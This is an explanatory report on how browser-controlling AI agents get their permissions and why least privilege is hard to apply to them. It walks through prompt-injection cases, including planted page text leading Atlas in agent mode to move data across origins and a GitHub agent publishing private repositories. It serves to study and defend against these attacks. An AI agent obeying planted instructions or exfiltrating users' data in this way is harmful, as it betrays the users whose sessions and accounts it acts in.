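# Permission models for browser-controlling AI agents and their readiness for production

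## What permissions are and how browser agents work

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser to carry out a task for a user. The user might ask it to compare prices or fill in an expenses form, and the agent works out the steps. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Google's Chrome with Gemini, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and found that they differed widely in how much of the browser the AI could reach. The most restricted products give the AI a limited description of one page, while most of the least restricted seem to operate the browser much as a person would.

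The second kind raises the harder questions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* advertises a product that reads the page "you're signed in to" before it clicks and types. People stay signed in to their mail, bank and employer's systems, so an agent working in that browser can act in their name on any of those sites. A permission model is the set of rules that determines what a program may do with such access and who has to agree to it first.

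### The basic terms

Suppose an office manager, Ana, asks an assistant to send the quarterly report to one person, her accountant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, uses a similar errand and distinguishes four terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech.

*Authority* is everything a program can actually read or change, directly or through the tools and credentials it can reach. If the assistant works inside Ana's open mailbox, it can read every message she has kept and write to anyone under her name. A *permission* is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as "may send mail from this account". A *grant* is the part of Ana's authority that she hands over for this task, with conditions the permission doesn't include: the assistant may send only this report, only to the accountant,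 and only after she has looked it over. An *approval* is an explicit yes, from the user or a designated reviewer, to one sensitive action or to a wider grant. Ana gives one when she reads and confirms the finished message, and she would give another if she agreed to let the accountant's colleague have a copy.

None of this reaches the mail service, which checks only a *credential*. A credential is the token, cookie or key that a service requires before it acts on a request. Services often limit how long one lasts. Microsoft's *Tokens and claims overview* describes access tokens that work for a short period, after which the program exchanges a second token for a new one. In a browser, the usual credential is a cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores when the user logs in and that the browser sends with each later request. The resulting signed-in state is a *session*, and the service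 treats requests made within it as the user's own. If the assistant's request carries Ana's cookie, the mail service therefore treats it as a request from Ana.

The assistant's authority can therefore be far larger than its grant, and the credential does not reduce the difference. Zhou and Zhang point out that the tools an agent can reach show what it can do, not what anyone has allowed it to do. They also note that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. Ana's assistant is allowed to read the report, for example, but it could then format the file on her own machine or send it to an online service that does the job better. Using the service would disclose the contents to another company, which Ana's request did not mention. Grants can also become outdated. If Ana changes accountants while the message waits in a queue, her earlier approval no longer covers it.

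### How conventional software gets its permissions

Desktop operating systems mostly assign rights to people. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that Windows checks the user's password at logon and then produces an access token, a record of the account's identity, groups and privileges. Unlike the web token of the same name above, this one stays inside the operating system. Every process run for the user has a copy, which Windows checks by default when the process tries to open a protected object. A spreadsheet and a game that Ana starts can therefore, by default, access much the same files. Developers can create a restricted token with some rights removed, but this takes extra work.

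Phones attach rights to apps. Each Android app runs in a sandbox, which isolates it from other apps' data, and needs permissions to reach anything outside. Google's *Permissions on Android* distinguishes low-risk install-time permissions, which the system grants automatically when the user installs the app, from runtime permissions for things like location, contacts and the microphone. Before Android 6.0, users granted these riskier permissions when they installed or updated an app; since then, apps have requested them while running. Google advises developers to ask as late as possible, so a messaging app should request the microphone only after the user presses the button to send an audio message. Apple's *Protecting the User’s Privacy* gives the same advice and has developers supply a sentence of explanation that the system can show with the request. Asking late helps the user judge the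 request, because the action that prompted it shows why the app needs access.

Browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser, rely more on permissions declared in advance. Some browser agents, including Claude for Chrome, are extensions. The developer lists the permissions an extension needs in a file called the manifest. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, the list can include named capabilities, such as storing data, and host permissions, which are patterns of web addresses where the extension may act. One pattern can cover a single site or the whole web. Chrome warns the user about some permissions at installation, and developers can mark others as optional and ask for them later.

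The Chrome Web Store also reviews extensions before publishing them. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* requires the review to verify that each permission is necessary and used appropriately. Extensions that ask for access to every site may wait longer, because they could collect a browsing history, scrape a bank's pages or harvest passwords. Review before publication has never caught everything. Google also re-examines published extensions from time to time, and when it finds malware it disables the extension on users' devices.

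A reviewer can judge whether a program needs a permission only if the code shows what the program does. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* therefore requires that an extension's full functionality be "easily discernible from its submitted code". Extensions may fetch data from elsewhere but not logic, and Google prohibits building an interpreter to run complex commands from a remote server, even if the commands arrive as data. An extension that gets each click from an AI model on a company's server seems close to violating this rule. However, one of the rule's two exemptions covers commands run through Chrome's debugging interface, which can give an extension control of open tabs. A browser agent could use this exemption to act on commands that reviewers cannot see in its submitted code.

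*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that permissions for phone apps rely on an app generally doing a fixed set of tasks. The developer can therefore write a policy for the app and show it to the user at installation, and an analyst can read the code to see what each permission is for. An agent has only a task described in natural language, which can change from one minute to the next.

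Asking at the moment of use removes the need for prediction, but an agent's request may still not make sense to the user. A microphone request makes sense because a developer linked it to the button the user pressed. An agent's request follows a chain of steps that no developer wrote, and the user may not have watched any of them.

### Origins and the same-origin policy

Unlike software that is reviewed in advance, web pages have always run without anyone inspecting their code first, and each page load can bring in new scripts. Browsers manage this by isolating sites from one another.

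The *same-origin policy* is the browser rule that stops a page on one origin from reading pages of another. Suppose Ana has her bank open in one tab, with the bank's cookie stored in her browser, and follows a link to an unfamiliar site in another. Without the policy, a script on that site could read the bank's page through her session and send her balance to a stranger. Roesner and Kohlbrenner explain that the policy also protects stored data such as cookies, and that it still applies if the unfamiliar site embeds the bank's page in a frame, unless the sites explicitly allow the exchange.

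An *origin* is the scheme, host and port of a web address (roughly, the protocol, the name of the site and the numbered channel on the server). Two pages have the same origin only if all three match. In an example from *Same Origin Policy*, published by the web standards body W3C, a page at http://example.com cannot access the contents of one at https://example.com because the scheme and port differ. The browser checks this by matching strings, according to CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of a university security textbook, so the wording on an unknown site cannot change the result.

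The details of the same-origin policy vary by browser function, and W3C says there is no single policy. For instance, a page may display an image from another origin, but its scripts may not read the image's data, according to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*. The common purpose is to let people visit sites they do not trust without those sites interfering with their sessions on other sites.

The policy restricts what pages can do, but Ana can still read her balance in one tab and type it into the other, and the browser will send it. An agent that can see both tabs and type can do the same, because the policy doesn't restrict it either.

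### The agent's loop

A browser agent consists of a model, a browser and a program that connects them, which developers call a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot control the browser directly, so the harness passes material between the two. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer Use*, two guides for developers, describe nearly the same cycle. Suppose Ana's accountant accepts documents through a web portal, and Ana asks an agent to upload the report there.

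1. The harness sends the model Ana's request in plain language and tells it which tool it can use. It may attach a picture of the current page. If it does not, the model's first reply is often a request for a screenshot.
2. The model returns an action in a fixed format: click at this point, type this text, scroll, press this key. In Google's version the point is a pair of numbers on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 laid over the screen.
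3. The harness converts the numbers into a position in pixels and performs the click in the browser.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. Google's also sends the address of the page.
5. The model chooses the next action from what it now has, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no further action, something fails, or a person or a safety check stops it.

The model can receive the page as screenshots. OpenAI also offers tools that give the model the page's text and let it use the page's controls. In another setup, the model writes short scripts that the harness runs. Users of a finished product see little of this. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a user typing into a panel beside the page and the agent acting on the page.

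The harness is ordinary software that a reviewer could read from end to end, but the reviewer would learn little about what the agent will do. In Google's sample code, the same few lines handle every click, whether on "Cancel" or on "Pay now". Those lines show that the agent can click, but what it will click depends on the model's replies, which do not exist until the task is under way. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such an agent as synthesising many programs on the fly.

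### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* occurs when an agent reads text and wrongly treats it as instructions. Suppose Ana's agent opens the accountant's portal to upload the report, and the page contains a line, perhaps in another visitor's comment, telling the reader to send the file to a second address as well. The injection works if the agent sends the file there.

The loop exposes the agent to this because instructions and page content reach the model in the same stream. The first request in Google's sample code puts the user's sentence and the screenshot in a single list. Each later round adds another screenshot to the same conversation, and the model uses all of it to choose its next action. Zhou and Zhang observe that a conventional program keeps its control logic separate from the data it handles. An agent instead decides what to do from input that mixes the two.

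Developers try to restore the separation. OpenAI tells them to treat everything on the page as untrusted and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission, and its guide supplies paragraphs saying this to add to the agent's instructions. But the model weighs those paragraphs along with the other text it reads. Companies also train models to rank some sources of instruction above others, but Christodorescu and colleagues regard this protection as "probabilistic at best". A model might ignore the planted line on most visits and follow it on one, whereas the same-origin policy compares strings and gives the same answer each time.

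The agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds on a page. If the portal has a notice that files must be in PDF format, Ana would want the agent to convert the report. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker. It discovers that the entry depends on another and summarises both. The agent has changed its task because of something it read, and the user is better off. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, but it is much harder for an agent to establish who wrote a sentence in the middle of a page.

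If the agent can see both of Ana's tabs, the unknown site can get information from the bank's page by giving the agent an instruction it will obey, without needing a script that can read the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several of the products they tested, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

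## The permissions browser agents ask for, and why

When an agent follows an instruction planted on a page, the damage depends on what the browser lets it access. Claude in Chrome is a useful example because Anthropic publishes the extension's permissions and the reason for each.

Anthropic's published list has 15 entries. *How to Use Claude's Chrome Extension and Browser Agent*, a guide by the storage vendor Fast.io, counts 16 for version 1.0.75, but the store listing for that version, Anthropic's *Claude*, gives no number. The difference may come from the version or the counting method. Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report*, an automated scan, found that the manifest packaged with version 1.0.93 declared `identity`, which Anthropic's list lacks, and left out `system.display`, which the list includes.

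Many of the 15 permissions are ordinary. For example, `storage` saves preferences, and `offscreen` plays a notification sound. Google's *Permissions*, the reference list for extension developers, lists warnings for seven of the 15. Users may see fewer, because Chrome omits a warning when a stronger permission already covers it, according to the *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

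The reasons developers publish for requesting a permission are not always exact. Anthropic says the `tabs` permission lets Claude open, close and switch between tabs. Google says extensions can usually do this without the permission, which adds access to protected details of each tab and carries the warning "Read your browsing history". Browy, another agent extension, gives the more exact reason that its agent needs the titles and addresses of open tabs to know which one the user means.

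### The debugger permission

The `debugger` permission lets an extension use the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the command language behind Chrome's built-in tools for inspecting and debugging websites. The extension attaches to a tab and sends it commands that can change the page, debug its scripts or monitor its network traffic (Google, *chrome.debugger*). Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2023), in *Chrowned by an Extension*, call this arguably the most powerful interface that extensions can use.

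Claude in Chrome uses it to carry out the model's actions. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026) traces the steps through the extension's code. When the model outputs a click on "Upload" in the accountant's portal, the extension attaches to the tab, moves a simulated pointer to the coordinates, waits a tenth of a second, and sends a press and a release. Other commands type text and take screenshots. The extension detaches when the model outputs no more actions.

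A script inside the page can also trigger a click, so a narrower design is possible, but browsers mark clicks from scripts as untrusted and a site can ignore them. Adom's *Permission Justifications*, written for another agent extension, lists trusted input as one reason for requesting `debugger`. According to Browy, the protocol also spares its agent from finding buttons by CSS selectors, which match elements in a page's code and can stop working when the site changes. An agent without the permission could probably fill in many simple forms, but it would fail on other sites for reasons its user could not see.

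Claude in Chrome has no reduced mode that works without the debugger interface, at least in Orion, a browser that lacked it. On Orion's feedback forum, the user ismi reported that the extension installed but did nothing when clicked, and another user traced the fault to the missing interface.

According to Chromium's FAQ, the permission should let an extension automate any website, including interactions that a page's own scripts cannot perform, but not change Chrome's settings, install other extensions or run code outside the browser's sandbox. Google also withholds some groups of commands for security reasons. These limits protect the browser and the computer, but they do little to protect Ana's mail or bank account, because those are websites, which the extension can automate.

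The same-origin policy does not restrict the debugger either. A tab can contain frames from several origins, and Google's documentation shows developers how to attach the debugger to each of them. Adom says its extension attaches only while an action runs, which shortens the exposure but does not limit what the debugger can access during that time.

### Access to every site

An extension normally requests access to sites through host permissions. Anthropic's list has no entry for all sites, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that the extension has permission to access content on every domain. The debugger permission alone would give the extension much the same access, and one of that permission's two warnings is "Read and change all your data on all websites".

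An agent's developer would struggle to list in advance the sites a task will need. For example, an accountant's portal might send the agent to a separate login page and then to a file-storage service.

Chrome has narrower options. The `activeTab` permission gives temporary access to the current tab after the user invokes the extension there, and Chromium compares this to sharing a page with an app on Android. Google also offers optional host permissions, which the user grants while the extension is running. Either would suit an assistant that summarises the page the user is viewing. But a task that runs in the background across several sites would have to stop at each new one until the user returned.

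Anthropic keeps the broad access and has its extension ask users for permission to act on sites. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, users can allow a single action or all actions on a site. This resembles a host permission, but the extension enforces it instead of Chrome, so Anthropic can change when the check applies. Anthropic already makes an exception for Claude Code, its programming tool, which can control the browser through the extension. In one mode, according to Anthropic, the extension skips its site check if an automated classifier has approved the action, unless the user has set a rule that denies any site. Chrome asks users again only when an update adds permissions, which a change like this does not.

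### Reading pages and running scripts

Anthropic says Claude needs `scripting` to read the text on a page. According to sshh12, the extension inserts a script that builds an outline of the page, listing each link, button and text box with its label and a reference number. The model can then choose a control by its number instead of estimating its position in a screenshot. The outline also covers parts of the page the user has not scrolled to. An agent limited to screenshots would have to scroll through a long page and might misread small text.

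But the permission also allows scripts that change the page, and the extension has a tool that runs JavaScript written by the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this the most dangerous capability an agent might have. Of the seven products they tested, only Claude for Chrome had it, and it ran scripts in both the main page and embedded frames from other origins.

A developer could limit the agent to fixed scripts for reading pages, which a store reviewer could inspect. The agent could then no longer write code for an unforeseen job, such as extracting figures from a badly built table. This would most affect programmers testing their own sites, while someone uploading a report would seldom need such code. Withholding the `scripting` permission would not be enough, because Browy and Adom both run JavaScript through the debugger. The developer would have to restrict the tools the extension gives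 the model, which Chrome's permission list does not describe.

Some of the other tools come from the same programming work. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome: A Threat Analysis*, a security firm's study of the December 2025 beta, found that Claude could list a tab's network requests. The list leaves out headers and message bodies, but Zenity warns it can still expose login tokens and session identifiers. Ana installs the same extension a programmer uses, although her errand needs none of this.

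### Links to programs, files and the screen

The `nativeMessaging` permission lets an extension exchange messages with programs on the computer that have registered for it. Anthropic's list describes this as a link to Claude Desktop and Claude Code that will work "once we enable that capability". That seems out of date, since the Claude Code documentation already explains how to use the link.

The link between Claude Code and the browser can save the user work. If Ana's report is on her disk, Claude Code can read the file and pass it to the browser for uploading, so she doesn't have to attach it herself. The link also lets a programmer have one agent edit code and then check the result in Chrome.

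It also connects web pages and local files, which a browser normally keeps apart. The sandbox stops a web page from reading files on Ana's computer, but a program outside the sandbox can read them and pass them to the browser. Anthropic therefore restricted Claude Code, which refuses to upload files that the session may not read or whose names are typical of stored credentials, such as private keys. A downloaded programming project also cannot turn on the browser connection through its own settings file.

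The `downloads` permission lets the extension manage the browser's downloads. Anthropic says Claude uses it to save files and open them as part of a longer task. Google lists a separate permission, `downloads.open`, for opening a file through the downloads interface, and Anthropic's list does not include it. Without `downloads`, an agent could still download a file by clicking a link, but the extension would have a harder time confirming that the file arrived and using it in the next step.

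Claude in Chrome takes screenshots through the debugger, so they have no separate entry. They show the model things that a page's text leaves out, such as a chart or a greyed-out button. An agent that used only text would handle articles and standard forms well but struggle with maps and drawing tools. Chrome also has a `desktopCapture` permission, with the warning "Capture content of your screen", but a browser agent doesn't need it to see a tab.

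A screenshot of a single tab can still expose content from several origins, because it includes everything the tab displays. An advertisement and the page around it appear together, even though neither could read the other's content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner inferred that Claude for Chrome saw frames from other origins through screenshots, because it could report the visible text in those frames but not the text further down.

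### The signed-in session

The extension reaches Ana's accounts through her session, though the list of permissions doesn't mention them. Zenity found that users of the December 2025 beta could not turn this access off.

Many errands require the user's logged-in session. Anthropic promotes using it as a way to work in Gmail or Google Docs without setting up a separate connection to each service. An agent in a fresh browser could compare published prices but could not open Ana's inbox or her page on the portal.

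Password managers offer a partial substitute. Anthropic describes a test version of a 1Password integration in which the user approves each login with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the details without showing them to Claude. This protects the password, but the agent still works in a signed-in session after logging in.

### Whether conventional software needs the same powers

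Some conventional software needs these powers too. Chrome created the debugger interface for debugging tools. The extension from BrowserStack, which makes software for testing websites, requests `scripting`, `tabs` and `cookies`. Chromium's FAQ gives password managers as an example of extensions that must handle highly sensitive data to work. Screen readers, which speak the contents of a screen for blind users, need to read nearly everything on it and operate its controls.

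Browser agents differ from other software with similar access in who decides how to use it. A password manager typically compares the site's address with the one saved beside the password, and the page's text doesn't affect the result. A screen reader presses a button when its user tells it to. A testing tool follows steps that a developer wrote, usually for the developer's own site. A browser agent's model chooses the next step after reading pages that strangers may have written. Their text can therefore turn the agent into what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another.

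Users of a browser agent have to trust its developer, as users of a password manager do, but they also have to rely on the model to correctly judge everything it reads.

Desktop agents raise the same issue on a larger scale. An agent that operates any program on a Mac generally needs two macOS permissions. Screen recording lets it see other applications' windows, and accessibility access, which Apple provides partly for assistive software, lets it read and operate their controls. An agent restricted to one application would be safer, but it could not copy a figure from a spreadsheet into an accounting program. The agent may see a private message in one window while it works in another, and no equivalent of the browser's same-origin policy separates them.

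### Extension, built-in agent or remote browser

Developers can avoid some of these permissions by running the agent outside a browser extension. An extension such as Claude in Chrome runs in the user's existing browser. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agent security, notes that this gives the closest integration but also exposes existing sessions and stored credentials. The extension at least declares its permissions and goes through store review, though the most important permission covers almost everything a website can do.

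A company can also build the agent into the browser. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes the usual design as ordinary browser windows plus a side-panel assistant that can act on the same pages as the user. The company controls the browser's code, so it can decide what the model receives without going through the extension interface. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, after the user clicked a button to summarise a page, Firefox sent the model only the main page's text and showed the user the prompt. Comet, whose assistant is also built in, let its agent read embedded frames and type into forms. The company can therefore limit a built-in agent tightly but doesn't have to, and the user has no extension manifest to check.

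The remaining design runs the agent in a separate browser on the company's servers. According to *Mind the Web*, such an agent starts without the user's cookies, saved passwords or files. It can still do research on public pages. For the portal errand, Ana would have to sign in through the remote browser and supply the report. Some remote agents, including OpenAI's Operator, let users do this and keep the login for later sessions.

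The isolation therefore weakens only for the accounts Ana signs in to. After she signs in to the portal, a malicious page might lead the agent to misuse her account there, but the agent could not reach her bank account. An agent in her everyday browser can reach both from the start. The drawback of the isolated browser is that another company's server holds her logged-in session for the portal. *Mind the Web* also describes a local alternative, a fresh browser on the user's own computer that likewise starts without her logins.

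### What seven products could reach

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how much these design choices affected the separation of origins. In late January and early February 2026, they ran seven products on a Mac, testing ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode.

The tests used simple pages about a person called Alice. One page said she liked cats, and a frame inside it, from another domain, said she liked horses. Each agent was then asked which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Other pages tested open tabs, password boxes and typing.

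| Product | Read a frame from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Read a password shown as dots | Typed text when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | After a switch to agent mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, in its logged-in setting | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse |
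| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

A "yes" means the agent did it at least once. When an agent failed, the researchers tried at least three more times in new chats. A "no" is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not always tell whether the agent lacked the access or its model declined to use it. If the model declined, a differently worded request might change the result.

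Reading across origins is most dangerous when the agent can also act. Copilot read tabs from different sites without asking, but it could not type into a page, so a malicious site would have had fewer ways to get the information out. Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could read a frame from another origin and also type text.

The researchers demonstrated the complete failure on Atlas in agent mode. While summarising a test page, the agent took text from one origin and entered it in a page belonging to another, which received it. The transfer worked in both directions between a frame and the page around it. The researchers consider transfers from the surrounding page into the frame more worrying, because sensitive sites often block other pages from embedding them, whereas many ordinary pages contain third-party advertisements.

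OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The demonstration used a simplified injection, so it cannot show how often a real attack would succeed. But it shows that when the model followed the planted text, nothing else in Atlas kept the two origins apart.

For the other three agents, Gemini, Claude and Comet, the study found only the preconditions. All three refused a simple instruction placed on a test page, and the researchers did not try to develop a more sophisticated one. With Claude, text in an embedded frame led to a change in the surrounding page, which was from another origin, but only after the user confirmed the action. The researchers had also switched Claude to a setting called "Act without asking", in which it follows its own plans without confirmation at each step.

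Chat history also carried information between sites, without any injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet answered a question about Alice with animals from several pages it had visited earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that an agent could repeat a false statement from one site in the same way. It might read a fake bank's telephone number and later give it to a user who asks for the real bank's number.

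In the FAQ they updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome because it can insert scripts into pages. They describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as having more limited agents and stronger security.

### What has changed since the tests

The products have changed quickly. Chrome with Gemini gained the ability to type during the study, when Google introduced Auto Browse in late January.

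In July 2026, OpenAI scheduled Atlas's retirement for 9 August, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026). It is moving Atlas features into a Chrome extension and a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, as BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reports. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* describes a further replacement, a remote browser on OpenAI's servers where agents can carry out tasks. The Atlas results may not apply to these products. Each needs its own test, partly because the extension and the remote browser start with very different access to the user's accounts.

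Claude for Chrome did not save its conversations when the researchers tested it. Anthropic has since changed this, and on most paid plans the side panel now saves every session to the user's account and makes it available on other devices. The study's finding about Claude's history is therefore out of date, though the change does not show that Claude uses a conversation from one site when working on another.

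The default approval setting also differs. The version of the extension that sshh12 examined in March 2026 asked by default before acting on a new domain. The new side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", a mode in which Claude reviews each action for safety and pauses only when it judges that something needs the user's approval.

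## Least privilege when the program chooses its own steps

A browser agent in Ana's everyday browser can access far more than any one task requires. This violates *least privilege*, an old rule in computer security that a program should hold only the authority its job requires.

The principle of least privilege comes from Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from his work on Multics in a 1974 article, which he and Michael Schroeder expanded the following year. The expanded version, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists eight principles. Under least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Having fewer privileges limits the damage a program can do, even if it isn't malicious but has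 a bug or receives bad data.

Saltzer and Schroeder use an airline to illustrate differences in authority. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger lists for his own flights. The airline can withhold those lists from the reservation agent because it knows what each job involves before anyone starts work. Least privilege requires this knowledge, since nobody can work out the smallest sufficient set of permissions for an unknown job.

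Least privilege is harder to apply to programs that request more access while running. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer, an administrator has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the file's access rules, and whether he can change who is allowed to change them. An agent that discovers its steps as it goes may need new access at any step.

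### Permissions depend on the plan

Zhou and Zhang compare two ways an agent could prepare a report. It could process a set of approved records locally, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an online analysis service. Suppose both reports would be accurate and complete. The second plan may need every permission it requests, so an administrator who trimmed its permissions to the minimum would find nothing to remove, even though the first plan could do the same task with much less access.

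Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. Among the plans that would achieve the goal well enough, the agent should look for a plan π that satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G

Here A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires, G is the set the current grant allows, and the symbol between them means "is contained in". Suppose the grant lets the agent read the approved records, process them on the user's computer and send the result to one recipient. The first plan needs only these three permissions, so it meets the condition. The second fails because it also needs to read the broader dataset and disclose it to another company.

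If several plans pass, the agent can compare how much each one accesses and discloses, what it costs and how much effort it requires from the user. If none pass, it can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the goal. An agent that skips the search and presents only the second plan will make the extra access look necessary for the task, and the user can't easily tell that it isn't.

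Some plans are hard to rank. One might read sensitive files without sending them anywhere, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing such tradeoffs, because neither plan is better under every policy.

The agent may also have to explore before it knows what a plan requires. Zhou and Zhang propose granting limited access for exploration first and considering any request for more access afterwards. This would suit an agent that searches a company's records, but a browser agent explores by reading web pages, so it may encounter a planted instruction before it has settled on a plan.

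### What one broad token allows

A coding example shows how large the excess can be. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in folders called repositories. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The user asks the assistant to summarize the open issues in one repository, a task that requires two read-only tools.

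If the user connected the assistant using GitHub's older type of access token with the broad `repo` scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent with this kind of access to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one limited to reading the repository in question would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be fixing a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. The user can either keep adjusting the token or leave a broad one in place. Having the agent ask for each extension may not solve this, since users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts.

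Conventional software often has excessive permissions too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs) that found 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. But if an ordinary job's code never deletes anything, its permission to delete goes unused unless someone changes the code or takes over the job, whereas an agent can use that permission as soon as its model outputs a delete command.

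### Permissions that are harmful in combination

The GitHub attack needed several permissions that each look reasonable alone. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The GitHub connection provided all three, since the agent could open private repositories, read public issues written by anyone and create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can see.

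Removing any one of the three permissions would have stopped this attack, because the attacker used the public issues to reach the agent, the private repositories to obtain secrets, and the ability to publish to get them out. A reviewer who checked the permissions one at a time could approve each of them and miss the risk of combining them.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, turns this observation into a limit. As Parkinson and colleagues apply it, an agent may not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and an external or state-changing channel in one session. The last property is broader than Willison's because deleting a user's files would count, even though no data leaves the computer.

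An agent in a signed-in browser starts with all three properties. Ana's mailbox alone could supply them, since strangers can write to her, her old messages are private and the agent can send new ones. Blocking the agent from sending mail would not be enough. Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request can send information out. For example, the agent could put private data in the address of a page it opens.

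Many ordinary errands need the same combination, however. When Ana's agent uploads her report, it reads a portal page that may include other people's comments, handles a private file and sends that file to a website. A strict Rule of Two would stop the errand or require an exception. The rule is good at identifying tasks that need extra protection, but enforcing it on all of them would remove much of what makes a browser agent useful.

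Permissions can also combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that a review of one agent's permissions may miss what it can get other agents to do. For example, an agent might be unable to read a confidential file but able to approve another agent's access to it.

His method maps these connections, treating two agents as connected if one can write to a resource the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. It then scores each connection by how far apart the agents' permissions lie in the organisation. Two resources that share nothing below the top level have a base score of 1/2, and the score falls to a quarter of its value for each further level they share. Sensitive resources can up to double the score. If a connection's score reaches a threshold chosen by the organisation, the other agent's actions count towards the first agent's "effective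 autonomy".

By this reasoning, the link between Claude Code and a browser agent deserves its own review, because Claude Code can read local files and the browser agent can send data to websites. Parisel describes the result as a measure of potential exposure. A connection on the map doesn't show that data has flowed through it or that one agent can control the other. He proposes the method as a supplement to conventional access control.

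### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, a way to give an agent more authority during a task without leaving it in place afterwards. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow further permissions up to a limit set by its owner. Each borrowed permission has a cost, which the system charges to a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions, can see the costs and return permissions early.

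Charging for access is an older idea. In 2004, a report for the US intelligence community proposed that employees spend "risk tokens" to obtain documents, with riskier access requiring more tokens. Later schemes relied on the threat of an audit to discourage people from overspending. That threat doesn't deter an agent, so Parkinson and colleagues have a separate program, the credential issuer, enforce the budget.

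The cost begins with a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which covers changes to settings or to other people's access. The issuer then multiplies the weight according to how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The multiplier is

1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the combination already present, including anything the new permission would add. Under the Rule of Two, one property out of three makes φ equal to 1/3 and the multiplier 1.5. With two properties, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three the formula would divide by zero, and the issuer refuses the request whatever the budget. These are the resulting costs per minute:

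| Rule of Two properties in the session | Multiplier | Read | Write | Administer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Three | None | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The multiplier applies to every permission the agent has borrowed, so adding a risky one also raises the cost of the others. Repeated requests add a further charge that fades over time. Loans also expire. In the paper's example, a read permission lasts up to 60 minutes and a write permission up to 20.

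In the example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository with a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 per minute. It can already read the repository's public issues, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public repository adds an external channel and raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together would therefore use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units per minute.

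The agent reads the code for six minutes, then takes write access for another six. The repeat charge brings the second stage to about 14 units per minute, and the two stages total 93 units. If the agent had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

Parkinson and colleagues also work through an attack. A planted instruction leads the agent to request access to one private repository after another to publish their code. The first uses 3.5 units of the agent's budget per minute, but by the eighth the repeat charge has raised the total to 49.3. The remaining budget is too small for a ninth, so the issuer sends the owner a single request that eventually covers 22 repositories. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to the eight it had borrowed, after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes.

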